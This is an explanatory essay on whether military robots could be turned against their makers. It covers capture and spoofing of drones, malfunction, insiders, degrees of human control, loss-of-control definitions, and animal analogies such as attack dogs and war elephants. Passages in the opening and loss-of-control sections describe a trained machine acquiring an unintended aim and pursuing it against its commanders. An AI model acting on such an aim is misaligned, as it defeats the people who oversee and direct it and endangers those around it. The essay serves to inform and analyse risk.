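# Could military robots be turned against the people who made them?

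## What does it mean for a military robot to turn on its makers?

Armed forces use robots to scout, clear bombs, guard borders and attack. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. This excludes a remote-controlled toy car, because its operator makes all the decisions. Everyday usage is wider and includes, for example, a bomb-disposal vehicle that an operator steers throughout. A robot of either kind turns on its makers, in the sense that worries people, when it attacks the side that built it or sent it out. People usually compare this to a guard dog, such as a Doberman, biting its owner.

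### Whose will the attack carries out

A robot can attack its own side without the change of loyalty that the dog comparison suggests, so it helps to ask who intended the attack.

A military robot may turn on its makers because an enemy controls it. Enemy soldiers can capture a robot, reprogram it and send it back. They can also take it over from a distance, for instance by breaking into its radio link. In either case, the robot may be working perfectly while following the enemy's orders.

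A robot can also attack its own side without anyone intending it to. A part can break, a program can contain an error, or a sensor can mistake a friendly vehicle for a hostile one. Lin and colleagues cite a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army that malfunctioned in October 2007 and killed nine of the army's own soldiers. Armies call an attack on one's own side fratricide, and human gunners have committed it for as long as guns have existed.

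A disloyal officer or technician with legitimate access to a robot could also use it against comrades. Lin and colleagues compare this with the old fear that a rogue officer might launch nuclear weapons, and they don't consider the problem unique to robots. Safeguards against it have to cover people and procedures as well as machinery.

The remaining possibility is that the attack serves an aim the machine acquired in training and no person intended. This case is the closest to the dog and to the films. Unlike a malfunctioning machine, which tends to behave erratically, a machine with a wrong aim could pursue it steadily and with skill.

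The division matters because each danger has its own remedy. Encryption can keep an enemy out of a radio link but will not fix a faulty sensor, and tests that find faulty sensors will not identify a disloyal officer. Remedies can even work against one another. Lin and colleagues point out that an enemy might exploit a "kill switch" fitted to shut a robot down.

Some cases are borderline. If an enemy jams a drone's navigation, drowning out the signals it steers by, the drone may stray and strike its own side's lines. The enemy has then caused the attack without choosing the target. Spoofing is much closer to takeover, because the enemy sends false positions that the drone accepts as real and so steers it onto a chosen trench. Insider attacks can also be borderline, since the insider may be working for the enemy.

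### Degrees of human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Many armed robots do not fit that definition, and there are four arrangements to distinguish.

Under remote control, a person steers the machine, aims and fires over a radio or cable link. Under human approval of each attack, the machine may find and track a possible target by itself, but it does not fire until a person consents. The military calls this "human in the loop". Under human supervision with a veto, the machine starts attacks by itself while a person watches and can call them off. How useful the veto is depends on how much time the person has, which may be a few seconds against an incoming missile. A weapon can also operate without supervision, either because nobody is watching or because there is no link that would let anyone intervene.

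Weapons in the last two groups are autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, explicitly counts weapons that an operator supervises and can override as autonomous. A single machine can move between groups during one flight. For example, an operator may fly a drone by hand until jamming cuts the link, after which the drone finishes the attack alone. An enemy can try to seize the link to a remotely controlled robot. A drone with no link avoids that danger, but its own side cannot call it back.

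Governments took more than a decade to agree on a description of these weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to a UN transcript, the chair of the treaty's expert group reported that its members adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. InfoCom's Greek news report *ΟΗΕ* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128 and summarizes the description as one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention.

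"Select" is the most important word here. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, a commentary from West Point, calls selection without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. It separates such weapons from software that only advises a commander, and from a missile that flies to a target a person has already chosen. According to another UN transcript from the September session, a system still counts as autonomous if a person chooses only the type of target, say any tank in a given valley, and the system itself determines which objects of that type to attack.

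*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who operates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. If friendly tanks enter the area where the weapon is operating, their safety depends on whether it can tell them apart from the enemy's.

### How autonomous fielded weapons are in late 2026

Weapons that choose their own targets are not new. In 2008, Lin and colleagues wrote that the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, appeared to make attack decisions without a person seeing the target or approving the attack. It is a last line of defence against threats such as incoming missiles, which leave little time for a person to decide. A weapon of this kind does not need artificial intelligence, according to A News.

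The evidence on weapons that hunt people and vehicles is thinner. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to "growing reports" of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, though the organisation campaigns for a treaty against them. InfoCom mentions press reports that Russia and Ukraine are testing fleets of autonomous drones. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. That claim remains unproven. Wreckage seldom shows whether an operator approved the shot, so outsiders struggle to confirm or refute such claims.

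Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, by one estimate reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. That figure covers all drones, including those that people fly by remote control, so it does not measure autonomy.

The United States says it keeps people in charge. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, quotes an official as saying that the Pentagon's "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". This can be true even while Phalanx guns stay in service, because a gun that follows fixed radar criteria need not count as AI. The story also describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and acknowledges that the speed of future war may require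 complete autonomy.

US plans are moving toward greater autonomy. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the command as still a concept and said the Pentagon wants a path to it by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 2 December officials were still setting deadlines for it. The US Army also wants faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous "fires", meaning artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028. Autonomous attack is well established in the defence of ships, and unconfirmed reports describe its offensive use. For other weapons, the United States, which has the best-documented plans, still says publicly that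 a person decides.

### Programmed and trained machines

The cause of a machine's behavior matters as much as how closely people supervise it. A sentry robot guarding a camp, for example, must tell friend from foe.

Engineers can program a military robot by writing out rules. One rule might be to fire on anyone who crosses the fence at night without a working radio tag. Under that rule, the robot would shoot a soldier whose tag had a flat battery, and it would be doing exactly what its makers wrote. But an investigator could read the rule afterwards, see what went wrong and change it. Some rules don't require the robot to recognise who someone is. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, said in a 2007 interview that he suspected the rule for an armed robot in Korea's demilitarised zone would be to shoot anyone in the zone. Such a rule is easy to program, but the robot would also shoot a friendly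 patrol that had lost its way.

The engineers can instead train the robot. They collect thousands of pictures, label each one "friend" or "foe", and run a program that adjusts a large set of numbers inside the system until its answers match the labels. A trained system is one that learns its behaviour from data or rewards in this way, without anyone writing out the rules. The sentry learns some pattern that separates the two groups of pictures, but it may not be the pattern its makers had in mind. If every "friend" wore summer camouflage, the sentry may have learned to recognise summer camouflage. It will then pass every test that uses similar pictures, but fire on its own side when they change into winter camouflage. The investigator will not find a line of code that explains the mistake, because the pattern is stored in the numbers.

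Programmed machines can also be unsafe. Lin and colleagues observe that a robot's software may contain millions of lines of code, that a test site may differ greatly from a battlefield, and that it is difficult if not impossible to certify any robot as free of errors. Real systems often combine the two methods, using a trained component to recognise objects and written rules to determine when to fire. Written rules differ from training in that the makers at least know what they asked the machine to do.

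### What it means to lose control

Loss of control means that the people responsible for a machine can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Writers on artificial intelligence mostly use the phrase in a similar way. In the preprint *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found definitions based on failed human oversight, on AI systems operating outside human control, and on systems actively undermining it. They object that this literature rarely explains what control is.

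They define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This has four requirements, which also apply to a commander with an armed robot. The commander must be able to set goals and change them. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so that someone notices a stray robot and can act in time. The commander needs enough capacity to cope with obstacles such as jamming; engineers call this requisite variety. And the goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. A takeover breaks the loop because the commander's orders no longer reach the machine. If the robot learned a wrong aim in training, its goals don't agree with the commander's, though the radio link may still work perfectly.

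Chin and colleagues add that control is a matter of degree, and that one must always ask who has it and at what level. When an enemy captures a robot, control passes from its owners to the captor, but when a gun malfunctions, its crew lose control without anyone else gaining it. An army can also lose control of one drone while keeping full control of the battle.

The two definitions differ over whether anyone controls a drone that nobody can recall after launch. Under the first, its crew deliberately give up control when they launch it. Under the second, the commander remains in control as long as such drones reliably hit what he sent them to hit. Governments have left room for the second view, since the experts' text of September 2026 allows people to exercise control indirectly, through measures taken before a weapon's use as well as during it. But the narrower first definition is the better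 guide for a robot that attacks its own side, because its reliability has already failed and a crew who cannot reach it have no other means of control.

### Where the worry comes from

The fear that robots will turn on their makers is as old as the word "robot", which Karel Čapek introduced in his play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers around the world, and governments arm them as soldiers. After a scientist at the factory changes how he makes them, the robots rise up, much as an oppressed class might, and destroy humanity.

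A military machine could endanger its makers without rebelling, by pursuing an aim it has learned. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this danger in a 1960 essay in *Science*, decades before anyone could build such a weapon. He argued that machines that learn can arrive at strategies their programmers did not foresee, and can act too fast for people to correct them. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily stop should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In one of his examples, a machine trained on war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

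By 2007 the US military had thousands of robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the questions had become more practical. Arkin held an Army grant to develop an ethical framework for battlefield machines. In an interview that HistoryNet republished from *Military History* magazine, he was asked whether hackers could take over robots. "Conceivably so," he replied. He said the problem was how to authenticate users, and that designers could secure such systems against most threats. He also said that robots could already learn "what constitutes a better target". Asked separately about a robot that refused an order, he suggested an override, perhaps a two-key switch, and said that whoever used it would take on responsibility for the action. The switch did not address hacking, but requiring two people to operate it would also hinder a lone insider.

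Noel Sharkey, a British professor of computer science, was more alarmed. In Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, from around the start of 2008, he said he could see no way for autonomous robots to tell combatants from non-combatants, and he proposed a global ban until they could. He also feared that terrorists would build or acquire their own drones, which is different from an army's robots turning on that army. Dennis Gormley, a missile specialist, replied in the same article that people who talk of robots running amok ignore how military organisations make decisions, since air force officials are slow to adopt anything that might make pilots obsolete. That argument is much weaker now that the Pentagon is planning a command for autonomous warfare.

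In their naval study, finished in December 2008, Lin and colleagues listed several worries, including malfunction, a rogue officer, and the capture and hacking of robots "that are then unleashed against us". The fear of an enemy using captured arms was old, but they saw one new feature. An autonomous robot would not need a human operator, which had been a weak point of earlier weapons. They judged hacking a near-term possibility but thought it would be "quite some time" before robots could manufacture other robots or radically evolve their own intelligence. Wiener's danger requires neither ability, only a machine that learns and a purpose that its makers specified badly.

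## What does the Doberman comparison claim, and do trained animals turn on their handlers?

People who compare a military robot to a Doberman that bites its owner are warning that the robot could turn on its makers. The comparison has no known author, and scholars who compare military machines with animals tend to choose other animals. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds his case around a Labrador called Buddy, while Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, use the elephants of ancient armies. These scholars ask how soldiers should handle machines that they can't fully predict, whereas the popular version is a reason to fear such machines. The Conversation's *Gun-toting robo-dogs look like a dystopian nightmare* rejects that fear and uses the pet dog to illustrate responsibility, since an owner must answer for a bite even if the dog feels no guilt.

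### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the popular argument has five steps:

1. People breed and train an animal to attack.
2. Training shapes the animal's behaviour but does not fix it.
3. So the animal may attack its owner.
4. Engineers also train armed machines.
5. So armed machines may attack their makers.

Evidence about animals can test the first three steps. The last two also depend on how closely a trained machine resembles a trained animal.

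Step 2 is the least controversial. Wood imagines two Labradors, one trained to retrieve for a hunter and the other to guide a blind person. Both will fetch on command, but the first runs straight for the object, while the second makes sure that the person it guides is safe. Their bodies are alike, so the difference comes from training. But Wood stresses that a well-trained animal can act against its handler's wishes, and that the handler can't see why it acts as it does. Similarly, a post on Just Security, a site about law and national security, says that animals that take part in fighting act independently, and that people can modify their actions through training but can't teach them the law of war.

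Step 3 is weaker, because "may" could mean either that an attack on the owner is possible or that it is more likely. Any dog could attack its owner, trained or not, so the first meaning gives no special reason to worry about attack dogs. The argument works as a warning only if breeding and training dogs to attack makes them more likely to attack their owners.

"Attack its owner" is also vague. It could mean that a dog singles out its handler and bites him, that it panics and injures whoever is nearest, or that it does exactly what it has learned to do, but in the wrong place. The comparison suggests the first, but most of the best-known military cases are of the other two kinds.

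### The Doberman and its reputation

Karl Friedrich Louis Dobermann, a tax collector in the German town of Apolda, developed the Doberman in the late nineteenth century. By the usual account he wanted a dog to protect him on his rounds, though he left no breeding records. Police forces and armies later adopted the breed, and the US Marines used Dobermans as scouts and sentries in the Pacific during the Second World War. Step 1 therefore fits the breed's origins reasonably well, but fits ordinary pet Dobermans less well, since most owners never train their dogs to attack.

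A protection dog has to threaten outsiders and leave its own household alone, so breeders had good reason to select for both. Duffy, Hsu and Serpell (2008) argue in *Breed differences in canine aggression* that, in dogs generally, people have probably never encouraged aggression towards owners and have probably bred against it. If so, a breed's aggression towards strangers is a poor guide to its aggression towards its owner.

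A Doberman's brain does not outgrow its skull, although a persistent story says that it does and that the pressure drives the dog mad, making it turn on its owner. A dog's skull grows along with its brain, and the brain does not keep growing through adult life. Vets do know a condition called Chiari-like malformation, in which the back of the skull is too small for the brain, but it is best known in the Cavalier King Charles spaniel, and its typical signs are pain and scratching. Even if the story were true, it wouldn't help the argument about machines, because an attack caused by a deformed skull would not be evidence about the effects of training.

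### How often dogs bite their owners

Duffy and colleagues asked owners to fill in a 101-item questionnaire about how their own dog had recently behaved in particular situations, rating its responses from 0 to 4. On the aggression items, a 4 meant that the dog had snapped, bitten or tried to bite. The researchers surveyed owners to avoid the usual sources on dangerous breeds. Bite records miss most bites that need no doctor, and they include big dogs' bites more often because those bites do more damage. Experts' opinions may only repeat a breed's reputation.

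They collected two samples. One came from members of 11 American breed clubs and included no Dobermans. The other came from an open online survey of 3,791 dogs of 33 breeds, including 144 Dobermans. The table covers a few breeds from the online sample and gives the share of dogs in each breed with at least one score of 4.

| Breed | Dogs in sample | Towards owner or household | Towards strangers |
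|---|---|---|---|
| Doberman | 144 | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Rottweiler | 210 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| German shepherd | 292 | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Labrador | 349 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Chihuahua | 56 | 5.4% | 16.1% |
| Dachshund | 68 | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| Beagle | 63 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Average of 33 breeds | 115 | 2.0% | 4.7% |

The Dobermans were slightly more aggressive than average towards strangers and slightly less aggressive than average towards their owners, as expected of a breed developed for protection. But the owner figure is based on only two of the 144 dogs. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 5%. The survey can't show that Dobermans are safer with their owners than Labradors are, but it is evidence against the belief that they are unusually likely to turn on their owners.

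It also casts doubt on the inference that a dog that attacks strangers will attack its owners. Duffy and colleagues concluded that aggression in dogs may be fairly specific to its target, with partly separate causes for each kind. The kinds do overlap, since dachshunds and Chihuahuas scored high for aggression toward both strangers and owners. More than half of the serious incidents with owners began when someone in the household took away food or another valued object. This kind of guarding is a real danger to children, but it is different from a protection dog using its training against its own family.

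The method has limits. The online owners volunteered, named the breed themselves, and may have played down their own dogs' aggression. An earlier Canadian survey of veterinary clients found that 13.2% of dogs had bitten a household member, against 2% here, perhaps partly because the questions here covered only recent behaviour. A score of 4 also does not measure injury. A Doberman's bite can do far more harm than a Chihuahua's, which may explain some of the Doberman's reputation.

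Later studies have dealt with some of these problems. In a large 2015 survey of Swedish dog owners, Asp and colleagues confirmed each dog's breed from its registration number, according to the National Canine Research Council, an American organisation that reviews research on dogs. In *Science* in 2022, Morrill and colleagues combined owner surveys with genetic data and found that breed explained only about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs. Breed was almost useless for predicting how easily something frightening or uncomfortable would provoke a dog.

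### Why counts of fatal attacks give no rate

Deaths might seem a better measure of danger than bites because they are harder to overlook. In *Breeds of dogs involved in fatal human attacks in the United States*, Sacks, Gilchrist and colleagues (2000) searched news reports and a Humane Society of the United States registry, and found 238 deaths from 1979 to 1998 with some information about the dog's breed. Dobermans or Doberman crosses were involved in 10 of them, pit bull types in 76, Rottweilers in 44 and German shepherds in 27.

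These figures do not rank the breeds by risk, because nobody knows how many dogs of each breed there were. In an invented example from Sacks and colleagues, breed X kills 10 people and breed Y kills 100. There are 10,000 dogs of breed X and a million of breed Y, so X has caused one death per 1,000 dogs and Y only one per 10,000. A dog of breed X is therefore ten times as dangerous, although its breed has killed fewer people.

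The number of deaths involving a breed depends heavily on its popularity, as the Rottweiler shows. From 1979 to 1982 the American Kennel Club registered 24,195 Rottweilers, and Sacks and colleagues found no deaths involving purebreds. From 1991 to 1998 it registered 692,799, and they found 33. Registrations are an imperfect measure of a breed's population, because owners of some breeds are less likely to register their dogs. The death counts may also be skewed. The search method caught only about 74% of fatal attacks, journalists may report attacks by some breeds more eagerly than others, and witnesses may identify an unknown dog as a breed with a bad reputation. Sacks and colleagues drew no conclusion that Dobermans were over-represented, but they still thought pit bull types and Rottweilers were, since the two accounted for 67% of deaths in 1997 and 1998 and could hardly have made up 60%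 of American dogs.

Even a reliable rate would not show whether dogs turn on their owners. The study classifies deaths by where the dog was and whether someone had restrained it, but does not report how many victims owned the dog that killed them. Patronek (2013), in *Co-occurrence of potentially preventable factors in 256 dog bite–related fatalities*, comes closer to answering the question. It covers American deaths from 2000 to 2009 and uses sources that earlier researchers had not obtained. The National Canine Research Council's *Dog Bite-Related Fatalities* (2015) lists the preventable factors this work identified, including victims with little or no familiar relationship to the dog, dogs kept apart from regular friendly contact with people, and the absence of an able-bodied person who could step in. A study of deaths alone can't show how common these conditions are among dogs that never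 kill. Still, the list suggests that the deaths involve strangers and neglected dogs more than well-treated dogs that attack their owners.

### Dogs that people train to fight

Most of this evidence concerns pets. Sacks and colleagues left out four deaths that guard or police dogs caused while "at work", and none of these studies gives a separate figure for dogs trained to bite. It is therefore unclear how often such dogs attack their handlers.

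Handlers allow for the possibility that a dog will turn on them. A dog that is straining towards a target and can't reach it may bite whoever is holding it, which trainers call redirected aggression. Wood names fear and frenzy as causes of animals' mistakes in war, and he describes how handlers try to anticipate them. The handler of a combat assault dog takes part in its training, learns which situations upset it, and decides when to take off the muzzle. Someone who buys a trained dog has neither the authority nor the familiarity to do this. Wood admits that owners can often sense that something is wrong with an animal but do not always predict its behaviour as well as people with technical knowledge.

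Such precautions fit the second step of the argument well, because handlers who supervise and restrain trained dogs are acting as though training leaves some risk. The precautions do not show that attack training makes a dog hostile to its handler.

### Soviet anti-tank dogs

The most famous case of a trained animal endangering its own army comes from the Eastern Front. In the 1930s, Soviet trainers began preparing dogs to destroy tanks. They put food under tanks and let hungry dogs crawl in after it. The army sent the dogs against German armour in 1941. In combat, each dog carried explosives in pouches, with an upright lever on its back. When the dog went under a tank, the hull pushed the lever over and set off the charge, killing the dog.

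The usual explanation is that the training was too unlike the battlefield. The dogs had practised mainly on tanks that stood still, without heavy gunfire. Faced with moving tanks and real shooting, some refused to go forward. Others ran back and jumped into the trenches they had come from, where their charges went off among Soviet soldiers. People often add that dogs chose Soviet tanks because they had learned the smell of diesel, whereas German tanks burned petrol.

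The programme certainly existed, but its results are much less certain. Popular accounts often repeat that, of an early group of 30 dogs, four exploded near German tanks and six in Soviet trenches, but they tend not to cite an original report. The Soviet claim that dogs destroyed about 300 tanks is no more reliable, since the army had an interest in advertising success. The diesel explanation is doubtful because the T-26 and most of the BT tanks, which made up the bulk of the Soviet tank force in the 1930s, also ran on petrol.

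It is plausible that some dogs ran back, because a frightened dog commonly runs to a person or place it knows. It is unclear how many did so and how many soldiers died.

If the account is broadly right, the dogs had not turned against their handlers. They had learned to fetch food from under a quiet tank, but the army needed them to approach an enemy tank under fire. When their training didn't fit the situation, they fell back on an older habit and ran to their own people for safety, which was deadly because they were carrying explosives.

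### War elephants that trampled their own side

Ancient armies used elephants for centuries to frighten horses and break up infantry, and ancient writers recorded several disasters. Feldman and colleagues retell some of these, relying on a modern book by John Kistler, but they assign at least one to the wrong battle. They write that elephants lost their drivers and lashed out in a confined space when Alexander the Great fought the Persian king Darius in 331 BC. The Greek historian Arrian places this in 326 BC at the river Hydaspes, where Alexander fought the Indian king Porus.

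In Arrian's account, Alexander's men surrounded the elephants, shot many of the drivers and wounded the animals. Maddened by pain, with no room to move and nobody to guide them, the elephants trampled soldiers on both sides. Porus's troops suffered more because they were packed in among the elephants, while the Macedonians had space to step aside. Arrian wrote more than four centuries later, but he drew on accounts by two men who had served with Alexander.

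Different things drove war elephants back onto their own troops. At Zama in 202 BC, according to the Greek historian Polybius, the noise of trumpets frightened some of Hannibal's elephants into charging back at his own Numidian cavalry. The Romans' ally Masinissa then attacked the disordered wing. Polybius knew veterans of that war, which makes him a comparatively good source. The Egyptian king Ptolemy IV won at Raphia in 217 BC even though, Polybius says, his elephants fell back on his own guard because they could not bear the smell and trumpeting of the enemy's larger elephants.

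At Megara in about 266 BC, the defenders coated pigs in pitch, set them alight and drove them at the elephants of the Macedonian king Antigonus Gonatas. Feldman and colleagues report that the elephants fled and the siege failed. Antigonus afterwards had his elephants live alongside pigs to get used to them. He treated the problem as a gap in training that more varied experience could fill.

One elephant did its damage out of attachment to its driver. In 272 BC, King Pyrrhus's men were trying to escape from the city of Argos when an elephant named Nicon missed its driver, who had fallen wounded from its back, according to the Greek biographer Plutarch, who wrote nearly four centuries later. Nicon pushed against the retreating troops to look for him, lifted his body onto its tusks, and killed people on both sides as it carried him away. The details may be embellished, but the story fits badly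 with the idea that an animal must lose its loyalty before it endangers its own side.

Feldman and colleagues note that drivers often gave their elephants alcohol before a battle, which made the animals more aggressive and harder to control. This is the closest the military record comes to the strong form of the Doberman argument, because the aggression the army wanted also put the army in more danger. But the added aggression came from alcohol rather than training, and the elephants still did not single out their own side.

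Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these stories, for the same reason that nobody can calculate one from a count of dog attacks. Writers remembered the battles in which elephants ran wild, but there is no record of how many elephants obeyed their drivers. Seleucus's elephants did obey at Ipsus in 301 BC, where they helped him win by keeping the enemy cavalry from returning to the battle. Kings kept buying and breeding elephants after the disasters, presumably because they thought the gains were worth the risk.

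### The driver's chisel

Armies also prepared for elephants that stopped obeying. The Roman historian Livy describes one method in his account of the battle of the Metaurus in 207 BC, where the Romans defeated Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal in Italy. Each elephant driver carried a mallet and a carpenter's chisel. If the elephant began to rush at its own troops, the driver set the chisel between its ears, where the head joins the neck, and hammered it in as hard as he could. Livy says this was the quickest way to kill such a large animal, that Hasdrubal had introduced it, and that the drivers killed more elephants that day than the enemy did.

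Livy wrote about two centuries after the battle, and his last claim is hard to reconcile with Polybius, who lived much closer to the events. Polybius reports that six elephants were killed with their crews and that four broke through the lines and were later captured without their drivers. He does not mention a chisel in his account of the battle. Later evidence for the practice comes from Ammianus Marcellinus, a Roman officer who took part in the emperor Julian's invasion of Persia in 363 AD. He describes Persian drivers with knives tied to their right hands, which he says they carried because elephants had turned back on their own army at Nisibis some years before. He also credits Hasdrubal with the discovery, so he probably knew Livy's story or one like it, but he had marched against Persian elephants himself.

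A driver could use the chisel to stop an elephant only if he was alive, still mounted and willing to destroy a valuable animal. At the Hydaspes, Alexander's archers and javelin men had brought down many of the drivers before the elephants ran wild. A living driver with time to act could sometimes save the elephant instead. Feldman and colleagues relate that in 1023 AD, agents of an Indian ruler drugged the water of the elephants belonging to Mahmud of Ghazni, whose empire stretched from Iran into India. The elephants rampaged through his camp and Mahmud ordered his men to kill them, but the drivers regained enough control to lead them into the forest, where they recovered.

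## Can a captured robot be used against the side that built it?

Russian units in Ukraine say they regularly bomb Ukrainian positions with captured Ukrainian drones. A drone has no loyalty to its owners, so its captors need only repair it and find a way to command it. If they can't get it flying again, they may still be able to copy it, read its stored data or learn how to stop similar drones.

### What a captor gains

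A captured vehicle and its weapon are worth roughly what it would cost the captor to get the same thing another way. A small quadcopter sold in shops is worth little, while a heavy bomber drone that the captor's own industry can't produce is worth a great deal. The machine can stay useful for months, until its parts wear out or someone shoots it down.

A captured robot's design can be more useful than any single machine, but only to a captor with engineers and factories, and working it out takes time. In the Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, specialists under Ukraine's defence ministry who take apart Russian weapons say that reconstructing a technology can take months or even years. Some electronic components are nearly impossible to decipher without the manufacturer's private information. But a simple and effective design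 may stay useful for years once a captor understands it.

Software is easier to copy than an airframe, and a captor who can read it can load it into many machines. If it includes a trained model, the captor can also show the model thousands of pictures to find out what it misses or misidentifies. Other machines with the same model will probably make the same mistakes. The owners can remove this advantage by retraining the model, but they then have to update the whole fleet. The captor may also find the model awkward to reuse, since a sentry robot trained to fire on the captor's uniforms will keep doing so until the captor retrains it or switches that function off.

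Stored keys lose their value fastest. A key is a secret number that lets a machine decode messages and prove to its own side's network that it belongs there. With a valid key, a captor might listen in or send messages that appear to come from the lost machine. Once the owners notice the loss and cancel the key, it is of little use, except perhaps for decoding messages the captor recorded earlier. Other data stays useful for varying lengths of time. Flight records might show a launch position that a drone crew can leave the same night, or an airbase that will stay where it is.

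The captor also learns how to defeat the machines he has not captured, but their makers can keep changing them. The Ukrainian specialists estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. A drone may therefore change once or twice before the countermeasure is ready.

Knowledge of where an enemy's designs are heading stays useful for longer. In 2025 the specialists received an intact Geran-3, a Russian attack drone that had run out of fuel and landed in sand without exploding. It had a jet engine, a camera and a modem that allows drones to relay signals through one another. Russia began using such equipment on a large scale in the summer of 2026. The single aircraft had given the Ukrainians early warning of the change, but they could not learn from it whether or when Russia would mass-produce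 the equipment.

### The American drone that Iran took in 2011

In early December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone operated by the CIA. Iranian state television showed an aircraft with little visible damage. US officials at first would not confirm that it was theirs, but on 12 December President Obama said the United States had asked for it back. Iran refused. The two governments have never agreed on how the drone came down.

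Iran said that its forces detected the drone 225 km inside the country and that a cyberwarfare unit took control of it and landed it. An unnamed Iranian engineer gave more detail in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said specialists cut the drone's communications and then sent it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base in Afghanistan. He said they used what they had learned from American drones that had come down earlier.

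The Americans said operators had lost control of the aircraft during a mission over western Afghanistan. One senior official said there was no indication that hostile fire had brought it down, and David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, later spoke of a problem with the aircraft. Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor, doubted the engineer's story and noted that an unnamed US official had called it "ludicrous".

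The drone's condition does not settle whether Iran hijacked it. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, argued that the largely intact airframe ruled out an engine or navigation failure, leaving either an electronic attack or a fault in the drone's command system. But some US officials said that the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display. American aeronautical engineers also objected that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by measuring its own movements and did not depend on satellite signals. If so, false satellite positions alone might not have diverted it. Experts quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the beast* doubted that Iran had the ability to hijack the drone, although the article called none of the technical hurdles impossible.

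Iran's account of the landing therefore rests on its own officials and one anonymous engineer. The American account is also incomplete, because it does not explain why the operators lost control. Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts, since Iran wanted credit for a technical victory and the United States would not have wanted to reveal a weakness in its drones.

What Iran learned from the aircraft is only slightly clearer. In April 2012 the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have extracted all its data, and in 2013 Iran released footage that it said came from the drone. US officials doubted that Iran had obtained much, citing precautions built into the drones in case they malfunctioned. People familiar with the original said that a copy Iran displayed in May 2014 was a static model, though Iran claimed a test flight that November. By 2016 Iran had unveiled two related aircraft,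 the full-sized Simorgh and the smaller Saegheh. The semi-official Tasnim agency said the Saegheh could carry four guided bombs.

The strongest evidence that Iran could fly a derivative of the RQ-170 on operations came in February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone. An Israeli general, Tomer Bar, called the drone quite advanced and said it emulated Western technology, and Israeli media described its design as largely based on the RQ-170. This shows that Iran could build a flying drone along similar lines, but not that it had reproduced the original's sensors or stealth. Iran had copied at least part of the design, but there is no public evidence that it ever sent the captured aircraft itself against the United States.

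### Ukrainian bombers in Russian service

The best-documented case of direct reuse is the Vampire, a Ukrainian six-rotor drone that often drops bombs at night. Russian soldiers call it and similar heavy drones "Baba Yaga", after the witch of Slavic folklore. *Лучший дрон россиян оказался украинским* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN of a Forbes article by Vikram Mittal, says that such drones carry up to 15 kg for up to 20 km. Russian companies have tried to build an equivalent, but most attempts have not gone beyond demonstrations and prototypes, and Russian troops now hunt the Ukrainian ones instead.

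The hunt works partly because the drones often fly the same routes and keep a constant radio link. Russian jammers can bring them down without damaging them directly, and they are large and slow enough for teams of snipers to hit. Xataka's *El arma nocturna más terrorífica de Ucrania tiene un problema*, which also draws on Forbes, adds that a hit on one rotor or supporting arm can disable a drone without destroying its frame. Sometimes the captors do not need to shoot. In Gazeta.Ru's *Российский боец захватил исправный украинский беспилотник Vampire* (2026), the Russian defence ministry says that a Vampire was flying home after dropping its load when a flat battery forced it down between the lines, and that a Russian soldier made his way around minefields and brought it back in working order.

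Soldiers and volunteers repair the drones in workshops. A Russian officer with the call sign Rezets told the state agency TASS that a drone hit by small arms needs little work. Gazeta.Ru reported in May 2026 that air defence weapons do so much more damage that his men have to build one working drone from two, three or sometimes four wrecks. They print some of the replacement parts. News.ru's *Российские мастерские модернизируют трофейные дроны ВСУ* (2026) describes a defence ministry video from the same month in which an operator says that his unit installs Russian software and then tests the cameras, motors and bomb releases.

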